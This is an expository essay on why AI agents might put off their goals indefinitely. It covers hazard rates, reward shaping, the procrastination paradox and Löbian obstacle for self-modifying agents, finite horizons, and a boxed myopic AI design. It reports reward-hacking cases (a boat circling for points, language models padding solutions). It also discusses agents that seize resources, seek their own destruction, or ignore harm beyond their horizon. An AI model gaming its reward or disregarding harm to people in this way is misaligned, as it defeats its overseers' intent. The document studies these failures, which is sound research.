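Some models of AI rule out endless deferral from the start. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) sets out to show mathematically that agents with very different goals would all gather resources. Its agent acts on a universe of separate regions. The agent's strategy must end with an action called HALT, and only the final state counts toward its goal. In the simplest example, the agent burns ordered bits for energy and uses it to change zeros to ones in the regions it cares about. It burns nearly everything in a region it does not care about.

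This supports the view that such an agent would take resources from people whose welfare it doesn't value, but not the view that it would never stop gathering resources, because every strategy available to the agent eventually halts. An agent in the real world has no built-in HALT, so something else has to make further waiting not worthwhile.

One candidate is the end of the world. Chakravarty reports that the economist Roy Harrod supposed an atomic explosion would finish everything at some distant date, so the explosion took the place of bliss in Ramsey's model. A more realistic assumption is that destruction could come at any time. Let the hazard rate h be the chance per year that something destroys the agent and its resources. The agent then survives for t years with probability e^(−ht), which reduces the expected value of later output just as discounting at the rate h would.

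If growth has no limit, a small hazard of destruction is not enough to make a machine stop investing and start producing. Suppose the machine maximizes the expected number of clips, with growth of 5% a year and an annual hazard of 0.1%. Each further year of waiting raises that expected number by 4.9%, so the machine never starts making clips. Because the hazard never goes away, something is certain to destroy it eventually, and it will have made none. A gambler who keeps flipping the triple-or-nothing coin is certain to end up with nothing for the same reason.

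Growth can't continue at 5% forever in a universe with a limited amount of reachable matter. Suppose that it slows as the machine's resources k approach a ceiling K, so that the growth rate at any moment is g(1 − k/K). If the machine converts everything into clips at time t, its expected output is k(t) × e^(−ht). Waiting raises this figure while resources grow faster than h and lowers it afterwards. The machine should therefore convert everything when its growth rate has fallen to h, which happens when

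k/K = 1 − h/g

With g = 5% and h = 0.1%, that is at 98% of the ceiling. Under this kind of growth, the ratio of what the machine has to what it has yet to gain, k/(K − k), grows at exactly 5% a year. If the machine starts with a millionth of the ceiling, this ratio has to rise from about one millionth to 49, a factor of 49 million, which takes about 354 years.

| Hazard per year | Share of the ceiling at conversion | Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait |
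|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 401 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 354 | 70% |
| 1% | 80% | 304 | 5% |
| 4% | 20% | 249 | 0.005% |

A machine that reduces its hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% waits only 47 years longer. A machine with a hazard of 4% waits 249 years, even though its chance of making any clips is then only about 1 in 21,000, because its expected output is nearly ten times what it would get by converting everything on the first day. The hazard therefore does end the wait, but a machine that only counts clips will take enormous risks first. With no hazard at all, the machine faces the same problem as in the bounded button example.

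The rule assumes that the machine converts everything in one go. If the ceiling is like the limit on a forest, where whatever is cut can grow back, the machine does better by taking a steady harvest. It should start when one more tonne of resources adds only 0.1% of a tonne a year to growth. It reaches that point after about 276 years, at 49% of the ceiling, and can then produce clips every year for as long as it survives. A steady harvest does not work if the ceiling is a fixed quantity of metal, because clips use the metal up.

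An agent that values each extra unit of output less than the last faces another difficulty once growth has stopped. It would like to spread its stock evenly over all future years, but a fixed stock can't be divided into infinitely many equal parts. Glycopantis mentions this in *Non-Existence of a Solution in a Finite Horizon Continuous Model* as a reason why some infinite-horizon models have no solution. A hazard solves this problem too. With g = 0 and the hazard h in place of the discount rate, the spending formula becomes h/θ, so an agent with θ = 2 and a hazard of 0.1% spends 0.05% of its stock a year. It starts spending at once, but it still has half the stock after almost 1,400 years.

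In an online debate, one side argued that a paperclip maximiser should deal with every threat to its existence before it makes any clips, and that it would never finish because it could never rule out unknown threats. A commenter writing as Gerardus Mercator replied by defining the machine's goal as the number of clips in existence, added up over all future time. A machine that makes one clip as fast as it can and then protects itself has a positive expected score, whereas one that only protects itself scores 0. A machine with this goal would therefore not protect itself forever without making clips.

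This shows that endless self-protection is a bad policy, but the machine could still end up following it if it judges each step separately. Gerardus Mercator expected that the machine would eventually judge itself safe enough to start on its goal. The growth model gives a reason to expect this when there is a ceiling. Protecting itself is worthwhile only for the time the machine still plans to wait, and a machine at 98% of its ceiling has little to gain by waiting. If its clips also need guarding, it can make them first and guard them afterwards.

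### Waiting for a colder universe

A machine that has gathered all the matter it can reach might still wait if it could achieve more with that matter later. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) described how this could happen for a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so each unit of stored energy will allow more erasures as the universe expands and cools. They estimated that a civilisation could do about 10^30 times as much computing by staying dormant until the universe is close to its final temperature. They suggested that alien civilisations may already be doing this, which would explain why we don't see them.

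Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in a published comment on the paper, argued that the gain does not exist. Erasing information takes energy because the disorder has to go somewhere, and the original argument relied on the assumption that a computer could dump it only into the background radiation of the universe. Today's universe also contains vast systems that are far from maximum disorder. A computer can use them to absorb the disorder from its erasures, one bit for each bit erased, and this rate does not improve as the universe cools. A civilisation that waits therefore gains nothing from the cold, and may even lose, since stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it.

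Even if the gain were real, a civilisation would have to be extraordinarily safe for the wait to be worthwhile. If cooling takes about a trillion years, a factor of 10^30 amounts to growth of only about 7 billionths of a percent a year. By the rule for hazards, an agent with a linear goal should not wait if its chance of destruction is above roughly 1 in 14 billion a year, and few agents could be confident that their risk is that low. The proposal is still a useful example of a wait that continues after accumulation has ended.

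### Whether an agent would expect to be destroyed

The rule for hazards uses the true chance of destruction, but an agent acts on its own estimate. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines what AIXI, the ideal learning agent, would come to believe about its own death. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to simpler ones. In some of these environments, the probabilities of everything the agent might perceive next add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and so perceives nothing more.

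Every risky environment has a safe twin that never kills the agent but otherwise gives the same relative odds for everything the agent could perceive. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Each time AIXI survives a risk, its belief therefore shifts toward the safe twin. Suppose an agent starts out believing that a 1% risk of death each year is 99 times as likely as no risk. Surviving a thousand years multiplies those odds by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so the agent then believes it is over 200 times as likely that there was never any risk.

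Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as it survives, whatever the true chance is. AIXI could watch a thousand similar machines break down and still conclude that it is an exception, because the hypothesis that AIXI itself cannot die predicts the same breakdowns in the other machines.

How much this delays production depends on how growth ends. Suppose the machine that starts with a millionth of its ceiling gives even odds to a hazard of 0.1% and to no hazard. As it survives, its hazard estimate falls from 0.05% to about 0.04%. It converts everything after about 372 years, compared with 354 for a machine that knows the hazard is 0.1%. The delay is short because growth slows near the ceiling much faster than the hazard estimate falls.

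The result is very different if growth slows but never stops. A machine that spreads through space at a constant speed gains resources in proportion to the cube of the time, so after t years its growth rate is 3/t. If it knows that the hazard is 0.1% a year, it should stop after 3,000 years, which it has a 5% chance of reaching. If it instead thinks there is a 50% chance of no hazard, it never stops, because waiting always yields more if it is safe, and more than half of its expected output comes from that possibility. That share grows with the length of the planned wait, reaching about 95% at 3,000 years. In this case, the risk of destruction can't end the wait unless the agent is sure that it is in danger, and an agent that learns as AIXI does becomes less sure with each year it survives.

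The theorem covers only the actions that AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so may go on believing that jumping would kill it. This limit could make deferral worse, because a machine that has only ever waited has learned that waiting is safe but not whether making clips is safe. The proof also relies on AIXI's particular way of weighting environments, and no computer could run AIXI. If designers gave a practical machine a firm belief that it wears out like other machines, it would not reason its way into believing it was safe.

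Whether an agent avoids death also depends on the numbers its designer assigns to rewards. AIXI treats death as a reward of 0 from then on. Martin and colleagues show that a similar agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if all are negative. The goal with θ = 2 has only negative values. If the chance of destruction is outside the agent's control, these negative values don't affect its choices. But if the agent could arrange its own destruction, it would prefer that to any amount of output, unless its designer gave destruction a worse score.

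### Being paid for the intermediate goal

In all the cases so far, the agent gathers resources only because they serve its final goal. An agent whose designer rewarded it for the intermediate goal can look the same from outside. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Because the target was hard to find by chance, they also rewarded the program for riding toward it. At first they did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near its starting point. It collected a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the target and lost nothing on the way back.

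The program earned a steady reward by circling, without having to reach the target. It was not postponing its arrival to gain more from it later, and no change in how it discounted future rewards would have made reaching the target worth more than circling.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as how close the bicycle is to the target. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

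γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, riding ten metres closer earns 10 units and riding ten metres back costs 10, so a full circle earns nothing. With γ below 1, the terms for the states along the way still cancel, and after n steps the extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the scores are bounded, the first part shrinks to nothing and every policy ends up with the same total. The extra rewards can help the agent learn, but they do not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward based on such moves is safe in every environment.

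The scores need to be bounded, which matters for an agent that gathers resources. Suppose a designer scores the paperclip machine by its daily capacity, which doubles every day, and uses γ = 0.9. The discounted score then grows by a factor of 1.8 each day instead of shrinking, so the extra rewards favour building presses forever. The designer could avoid this by capping the score.

Later systems have behaved like the bicycle. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

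The same thing has happened with language models. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics problems and rewarded them for good steps as well as correct answers. The models could get high rewards by repeating steps that were correct but unnecessary. One fix rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. As in the shaping theorem, most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up, so a model can no longer collect unlimited reward by padding its solution.

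The boat kept circling even though its race had a deadline only minutes away. A designer whose machine is piling up presses could tell the two problems apart by watching what it does once more presses would no longer help it make more clips. A machine that was investing would then start making clips, while one rewarded for presses would keep building them.

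## Leaving the task to a later self or successor

An agent can put off its goal forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose there is one agent for each time step, and each gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses a button, no matter how long that takes, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the growing button, this one has a best policy, because an agent that presses at once gets 1, the highest possible utility.

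Each agent follows a rule that seems harmless. If it can prove that a later agent will press the button, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. The first agent can then reason as follows:

1. The next agent follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or find a proof that a later agent will.
2. If it finds a proof, then a later agent really will press, because the next agent's proofs are reliable.
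3. Either way, someone after the first agent presses the button.
4. The first agent has now proved that a later agent will press, so its rule tells it not to.

Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody presses and they all get 0. The argument shows only that each agent will either press or have reason to think a later one will. That reason is the same argument applied to the later agent, so the argument never establishes that any agent presses.

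### Why a self-improving AI needs to trust its successor

The agents in the series could be one machine at different times, or successive machines that each build the next. An AI that plans to rewrite its own code has to judge the new version before running it. It can't do this by predicting everything the new version will do, because a version it could predict that closely would not be much cleverer than it is. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, describe the task as reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent. The AI therefore needs a general reason to trust the new version, for example that it acts only on what it can prove and that what it proves is true.

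In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. They called these agents tiling agents because the design repeats from one to the next like tiles. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that produced much of the work on this problem.

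Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives the example of a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and rules of proof, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can infer that A has a proof, but it can't infer from this that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise in the machine's own reasoning if it has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long to write out.

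The machine lacks the principle that whatever its system proves is true, which logicians call the soundness of the system. Löb's theorem, from 1955, explains why the machine can't prove this principle within its own system. A consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

To see why, suppose that a system S proves "if A has a proof, then A is true" but does not prove A. Adding "A is false" to S then causes no contradiction. The enlarged system proves that S has no proof of A, because otherwise A would be true. But if S has no proof of A, the enlarged system is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that.

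A version of Löb's theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that play a game against copies of themselves. Each program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. By the theorem, both find one when the limit is large enough, so both cooperate. Finding the proof helps make the proved statement true in that game, but helps make it false in the button case, because an agent that proves the button will be pressed later doesn't press it.

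### Too much trust or too little

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) models an AI that has to justify its own rewrites. The AI has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The AI does not trust this component, so each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The AI checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is valid. A designer who believes in the proof system can conclude that the AI will do no worse than its default.

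Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a new agent of the same design, and tries to use the designer's argument to show that the new agent is safe. That argument assumes that whatever the new agent proves is true. If both agents use the same consistent system, Löb's theorem implies that the first agent can't prove this assumption. An agent that reasons in standard set theory therefore can't use the argument to approve even a harmless rewrite. This problem is called the "Löbian obstacle".

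A designer might add the missing assumption as an axiom. The system would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem makes it inconsistent, so it could prove anything. The button example shows how plausible the resulting mistakes can look. Suppose the agent presses by default, which is worth 1. If it does nothing, it will be in the same position at the next step, where it will either press or take an action that it has proved to be worth at least as much as pressing. The agent concludes that doing nothing now is also worth at least 1, so it approves doing nothing at every step.

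An agent that uses standard set theory can't complete this argument, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory avoids the procrastination paradox, and a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Using a different system for each successor looks promising. But Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a technical note from 2013, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that limits what this can achieve. Take an infinite series of theories that all include ordinary arithmetic, in which each theory proves the next one sound. Every theory in the series then has only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which everything the theory proves is true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic has extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and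 all the rest. So none of these theories is sound about the ordinary natural numbers. (The series has to be one that arithmetic can describe, but so would any series that an AI could use.)

Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem, and the button example shows why. If each agent uses its own theory from the series, it can prove the next agent's theory sound and complete the argument for waiting, so nobody presses. The first theory proves that some agent presses the button. The same theory also proves that agent 1 doesn't, that agent 2 doesn't, and so on, because it can check the proof that led each agent to wait. These claims can all be true together only if the press happens at a step later than every ordinary step.

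No contradiction has to follow, because the theory can rule out a press by each agent individually without proving that no agent ever presses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed a consistent series of this kind. An AI could therefore pass every test for contradictions and still wait for a press that never happens.

### What the repairs cost

The most direct repair is to make the series of successors end. Let T₀ be set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor on these grounds, so it presses the button itself. Any ordering of successors works if every path through it ends. Logicians call such an ordering well-founded.

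An agent that starts with T₇ can justify only seven rewrites this way. Each successor also has to use a weaker theory than its predecessor, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, even though the goal was to build a better agent. Starting with a much higher number only postpones the last rewrite.

In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein constructs an endless series by requiring less trust, since each theory proves only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein numbers every possible proof in set theory. Theory n consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that if proof n does not derive a contradiction in set theory, then theory n + 1 is consistent. Theory n can check proof n mechanically and, if it derives no contradiction, conclude that theory n + 1 is consistent. If set theory is consistent, every theory in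 the series is sound.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough to trust its proofs about some goals but not others. If the successor proves "the world is never destroyed" and this is false, then the world is destroyed at some particular step. The theory could in principle prove that by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, the claim is true. But a proof of "someone eventually presses the button" need not lead to a contradiction if the claim is false, because no particular step shows that it is false. Fallenstein's agents can therefore pass on the task of preventing something forever, but this method does not let them pass on the task of eventually doing something.

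Discounting extends the method to more goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, all rewards from the fiftieth step of delay onwards add up to at most about 0.05. If a claim that one plan is at least as good as another is false, finitely many steps are therefore enough to show it, because the remaining rewards become too small to reverse the comparison. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an indefinite series of rewrites. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to press the button now, since a press now is worth 1 and a press at the next step is worth 0.9.

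This is the continuity condition that guarantees a best policy for a single agent, and it has the same drawback. An AI that discounts could not share the goal of someone who wants a wonderful civilisation to last for ever and thinks no finite length of time would be almost as good.

Doubt about the successor might also make an agent press. If each handover carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the whole series, waiting is worth at most 0.999, compared with 1 for pressing now. Waiting offers no gain to offset that risk, so the agent presses at once. The same hazard had much less effect on the paperclip machine, because its resources grew by 5% a year while it waited.

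The failure has to be one that later agents can't correct. Suppose instead that each later agent independently has a 1% chance of forgetting to press, and that the series continues regardless. Some agent will then eventually press with probability 1, so the first agent still has no reason to do it. Agents can also press by accident. If every agent means to wait but has a 1% chance of pressing by mistake, the chance that nobody presses within a thousand steps is about 1 in 23,000. However, a machine that depends on such mistakes will presumably make them in its other work too. An agent that doubts its successors, on the other hand, may keep jobs that a more capable successor would do better.

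### Probabilities and other logics

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities might be able to avoid it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post, announced a system by Paul Christiano for this purpose. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Reflective oracles show how this can happen. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random. Suppose each agent asks the oracle for the probability that a later agent will press. The agent must press if the answer is below 1, and may press or not if the answer is exactly 1.

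Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button were below 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which would make the first probability 1. To avoid this contradiction, the oracle must answer 1 to every agent, and every agent is free to wait. The oracle can give these answers without breaking its rules even if no agent ever presses. Its answer for each agent has to agree with its answer for the next one, but no rule requires any agent to actually press. Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other without contradiction, but they leave the button problem unsolved unless the designer also adds something like continuity.

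Weaver instead changes the condition under which the machine may act. He adds a predicate to arithmetic meaning "assertible", or rationally justified, and constructs a system that proves that each of its own theorems is assertible. The machine can therefore conclude from its assistant's report that A is assertible, which is enough for it to act. The system leaves out the general rule that whatever is assertible is true, because that rule would bring back a contradiction.

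This seems to handle the button too. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, his system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any number of layers. "A later agent presses" can be written as a statement of arithmetic about programs, so if an agent waits only when it has a proof of this kind, a later agent will press. The drawback is that the machine acts on claims it can't prove true, and the designer has to decide in advance that this is good enough.

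The difficulty also affects logics not designed for self-improving machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use the standard logics.

### Is it too much to ask for the right answer?

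The objection that infinite problems are too unrealistic to take seriously also came up in an online discussion of this paradox. The best answer there was that people immediately see that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case. A formal account of reasoning that misses this leaves out something people do, and a designer should want to know what that is before relying on the account in an AI.

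This answer is partly convincing, though people's intuitions about infinity are often wrong. A better reason for concern is that the faulty theories also make mistakes about ordinary programs. Suppose the agents search for proofs only up to a fixed length, which is long enough to find the argument for waiting. A program that checks each agent in turn and stops when one presses will run for ever, but the first agent's theory proves that it will stop. A machine using that theory could start such a program and wait for a result that never comes, even if nothing else about its situation were infinite.

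*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to relying on proof because an agent's proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, such as how reliable its memory is, and so are no safer than statistical estimates. That seems right about the physical world. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about physical surroundings, but think an AI would probably still use it to become very confident about the code of its next version.

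### Trust without proof

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

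An agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects its utility. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes only one decision and has no later decision to trust. They prove a similar result for an agent that makes each choice separately, but under stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one later choice and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available then. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

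These assumptions exclude endless chains of self-modification, and the definitions separately exclude loops of modifications that never settle. This rules out, by assumption, the version of the problem in which each machine rewrites itself and leaves the job to its successor, but not the version in which a machine simply waits. An agent that is sure its later self will press the button has no wish to modify that self, so it trusts that self in the required sense, but it also has no reason to press the button now. The assumption about later choices even allows the agent to overestimate them, which is the mistake that keeps the button from being pressed.

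*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon, which avoids the paradox because the series of successors ends. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that a self-modifying system should require a proof for every change. This works well when there is a proof to check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) groups such systems with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that doing so raises expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares had already found that a Gödel machine meets the Löbian obstacle when it tries to approve a successor with the same proof system, because it must then guarantee that proofs the successor hasn't written yet are sound.

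## Giving the agent a finite lifespan

Suppose the paperclip machine counts only the clips it makes in its first thirty days. It still starts with presses that make 100 clips a day, and a day of building still doubles them. Its best plan is to build for 28 days and make clips on the last two, which yields about 54 billion. (Building for a 29th day gives the same total, because one day at double the capacity makes as many clips as two days at the original capacity.) The deadline does get the machine to make clips, but only after it has spent 93% of its time building.

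### How long an agent with a deadline waits

Slower growth gives the same pattern. Suppose each tonne of machinery produces g tonnes of output a year, which the machine can turn into clips or into more machinery. It counts every clip it makes before year T equally and nothing after that. A tonne of output that it turns into clips in year t counts as one tonne. A tonne that it invests becomes machinery that yields g tonnes a year for the remaining T − t years, so it is worth at least g(T − t). Investing is better as long as this is above 1, so the machine should invest everything until

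t = T − 1/g

and then turn all its output into clips.

With growth of 5% a year and a life of 100 years, the machine invests for 80 years and makes clips for 20. If it starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, it has about 54,600 tonnes by year 80. It then makes 2,730 tonnes of clips a year, or 54,600 tonnes in total. Waiting therefore serves its goal better, since a machine that made clips from the first year would make only 5,000 tonnes.

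| Growth per year | Lifetime | Years investing | Years producing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 98 | 2 |

A machine whose lifetime is shorter than 1/g starts producing at once. Once the lifetime is longer than 1/g, any extra time only lengthens the wait before it starts producing. Chakravarty found the same pattern in ever longer planning periods. A designer who wants early results therefore has to know how fast the machine can grow, and a machine that improves its own methods may grow faster than the designer expected.

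These figures assume that the machine can't turn its machinery into clips. If it could melt everything down instantly, it would grow without making any clips until the last moment of year 100, then convert all its machinery into about 148,000 tonnes of them.

Some insects follow a similar schedule. A colony of annual wasps begins in spring and dies in autumn, and only its young queens and males can pass on its genes. Workers gather food and raise more young, so they correspond to machinery. The thesis *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* calculated which schedule produces the most queens and males by the end of the season. If returns are constant, so that twice the food always raises twice the young, the colony should raise only workers until about one generation before the end and then only queens and males. The thesis used this model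 to explain the sudden switch in colonies of two wasp species, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*.

Other species raise workers and breeders at the same time for part of the season. The model allows for this if returns diminish, but biologists more often explain it as a hedge against a season of uncertain length. A colony that waits for the ideal date loses everything if the frost comes early. A machine that knew only roughly when its life would end would face the same risk, which is a reason to expect less waiting than the formula gives. The insects are only loosely comparable to a planning agent, though, because natural selection shaped their schedule over many generations and individual wasps don't have to work out when to stop raising workers.

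A fixed lifetime also has a mathematical use. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gave his ideal agent AIXI a life of m steps, mainly because the calculation might not converge as m grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter point out the drawback that someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

### A deadline that keeps moving

An AI with a horizon of five seconds might have a fixed lifetime, caring about the first five seconds of its existence and then about nothing. Or it might have a moving horizon, always caring about the next five seconds. Two people arguing online about whether such an AI would be rational disagreed until they noticed that they had different versions in mind.

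Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a moving horizon can put off acting for ever. In their example, the agent can act only once, and acting at step t gives a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), which is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2. The agent counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. At step 0 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits and plans to act at step 1. At step 1 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, so it waits again. The reward is always higher at the next step, so the agent never acts and never gets any reward.

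If the agent has a fixed lifetime covering steps 0 to 9, it plans at step 0 to act at step 9, where it will get 10/11. This is still its best plan at step 5, and at step 9 it acts, because it counts nothing that comes later.

The agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent because it gives step 1 and step 2 equal weight from the beginning and never changes this. The agent with a moving horizon is time-inconsistent. At step 0 it gives step 1 full weight and step 2 none, but on reaching step 1 it gives them equal weight. It may then abandon its original plan for the payoff at step 2, which counted for nothing when it made that plan.

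With a moving horizon, the machine in the growth example either invests for ever or never invests. Suppose it can grow at a rate g of 5% a year. If it always looks 100 years ahead, it plans to invest for 80 years and then produce. A year later it again plans to invest for 80 years, so it never makes a clip. If it always looks only ten years ahead, it never invests and makes 50 tonnes of clips a year for ever. The threshold between the two outcomes is a window of 1/g, or 20 years.

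People can accidentally prolong an agent's delay by extending its deadline before it arrives. Suppose the operators of the machine with a 100-year life are pleased with its growth, and in year 79 they extend its deadline by another century. The machine has made nothing so far, and it now has good reason to make nothing for another hundred years.

Chess programs have long used moving horizons without much trouble. A program that searches ten moves ahead, plays one move and then searches ten moves ahead again has the same kind of horizon as the agent that never acts. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing agents, presumably because few games reward waiting. In most positions the opponent exploits any delay, so a win available now may be gone next move. The danger is greater in positions the program has already won. If it rates a win in five moves as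 highly as a win in three, it may keep moving without finishing the game, so programmers often give quicker wins a higher score.

Fixed-depth search has a related fault called the horizon effect. If a chess program finds that it will lose its queen, it may give up a pawn or two to delay the loss until just after the last move it examines. It then rates its position as better, though it will still lose the queen as well as the pawns.

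### Harm that comes after the end

The commenter who worried about an immortal AI thought that its lifespan would have to be long, or else it would ignore pollution and the depletion of resources. Suppose a process gives the machine one extra tonne of clips now but reduces output by ten tonnes fifteen years later. A machine with ten years to live uses the process throughout its life. A machine with a hundred years to live avoids it until year 85 and uses it from then on. A longer life reduces the share of years in which the machine ignores the later loss, but it still does so for the last fifteen.

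Depletion follows the same pattern. A fishing company that places no value on anything after year T has no reason to leave any fish in the sea then, whether T is ten years away or a hundred. The longer-lived company conserves the stock for longer, because the fish it leaves will produce young that it can catch later, but it still takes everything it can at the end.

A long life also gives the machine a reason to avoid harm only when that harm reduces its own output. If the pollution kills fish but doesn't damage the presses, a paperclip machine will ignore it in both year 5 and year 95.

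The lifespan's two purposes also conflict. The machine will produce at once only if its life is shorter than 1/g, and it will take account of a harm that appears after L years only if its life is longer than L. Both are possible if L is less than 1/g, as when growth is 5% a year and the harm appears within ten years, though the machine will still be careless near the end of its life. If it grows at 50% a year, it needs a life of under two years to start producing immediately. Most environmental damage takes longer than that to appear, so no lifespan would both make this machine produce at once and make it take account of such damage.

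A designer could instead score the state that the machine leaves behind. This would deter it from poisoning the river if the penalty were larger than anything it could gain by doing so. But the designer would have to think of every kind of damage and set a penalty for each, since any damage left off the list would go unpenalized. Damage that shows only after the final inspection is especially hard to score, because the designer has to predict it.

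A score for what is left behind can also bring back the waiting. Suppose the designer doesn't want the machine to run its machinery into the ground, and so counts each tonne of working machinery at the end as b tonnes of clips. An invested tonne is now worth g(T − t) + b, and the machine switches to production at

t = T − (1 − b)/g

With growth of 5% and b = 0.5, the machine produces for the last 10 years instead of the last 20. If b is 1 or more, it never produces. The designer has to reward the machine enough for preserving its equipment that it doesn't wreck it, but not so much that equipment becomes the goal.

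People could also give the machine short terms and take over between them to inspect the river, repair the machinery and decide whether to run another term. But a machine with one-year terms and growth of 5% never has a reason to invest, so it makes 5,000 tonnes in a hundred terms, compared with 54,600 in a single term of a hundred years. People could order it to invest, but then they would be doing the long-term planning. They would also have to foresee harm that takes fifteen years to appear, because by the time a yearly inspection found it, fifteen years of damage would already be on the way.

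### Designs that limit the horizon

The simplest proposal is to put the time limit into the goal itself. An AI that only wants to give a good answer to the question someone has just asked would seem to have no need for the resources of other planets. For this to work, the time limit has to be short as well as definite. In an online discussion of short-term goals, one commenter pointed out that biting an apple in your hand now takes no preparation, but biting it in a trillion years requires securing enough resources to keep yourself and the apple in existence until then. Others pointed out that people will want AI systems for long projects, such as dealing with climate change, so a time limit rules out some of the most useful work.

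*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic AI, a design that runs in short episodes with people in control between them. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The AI chooses its text to get the most reward in the current episode, which has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it.

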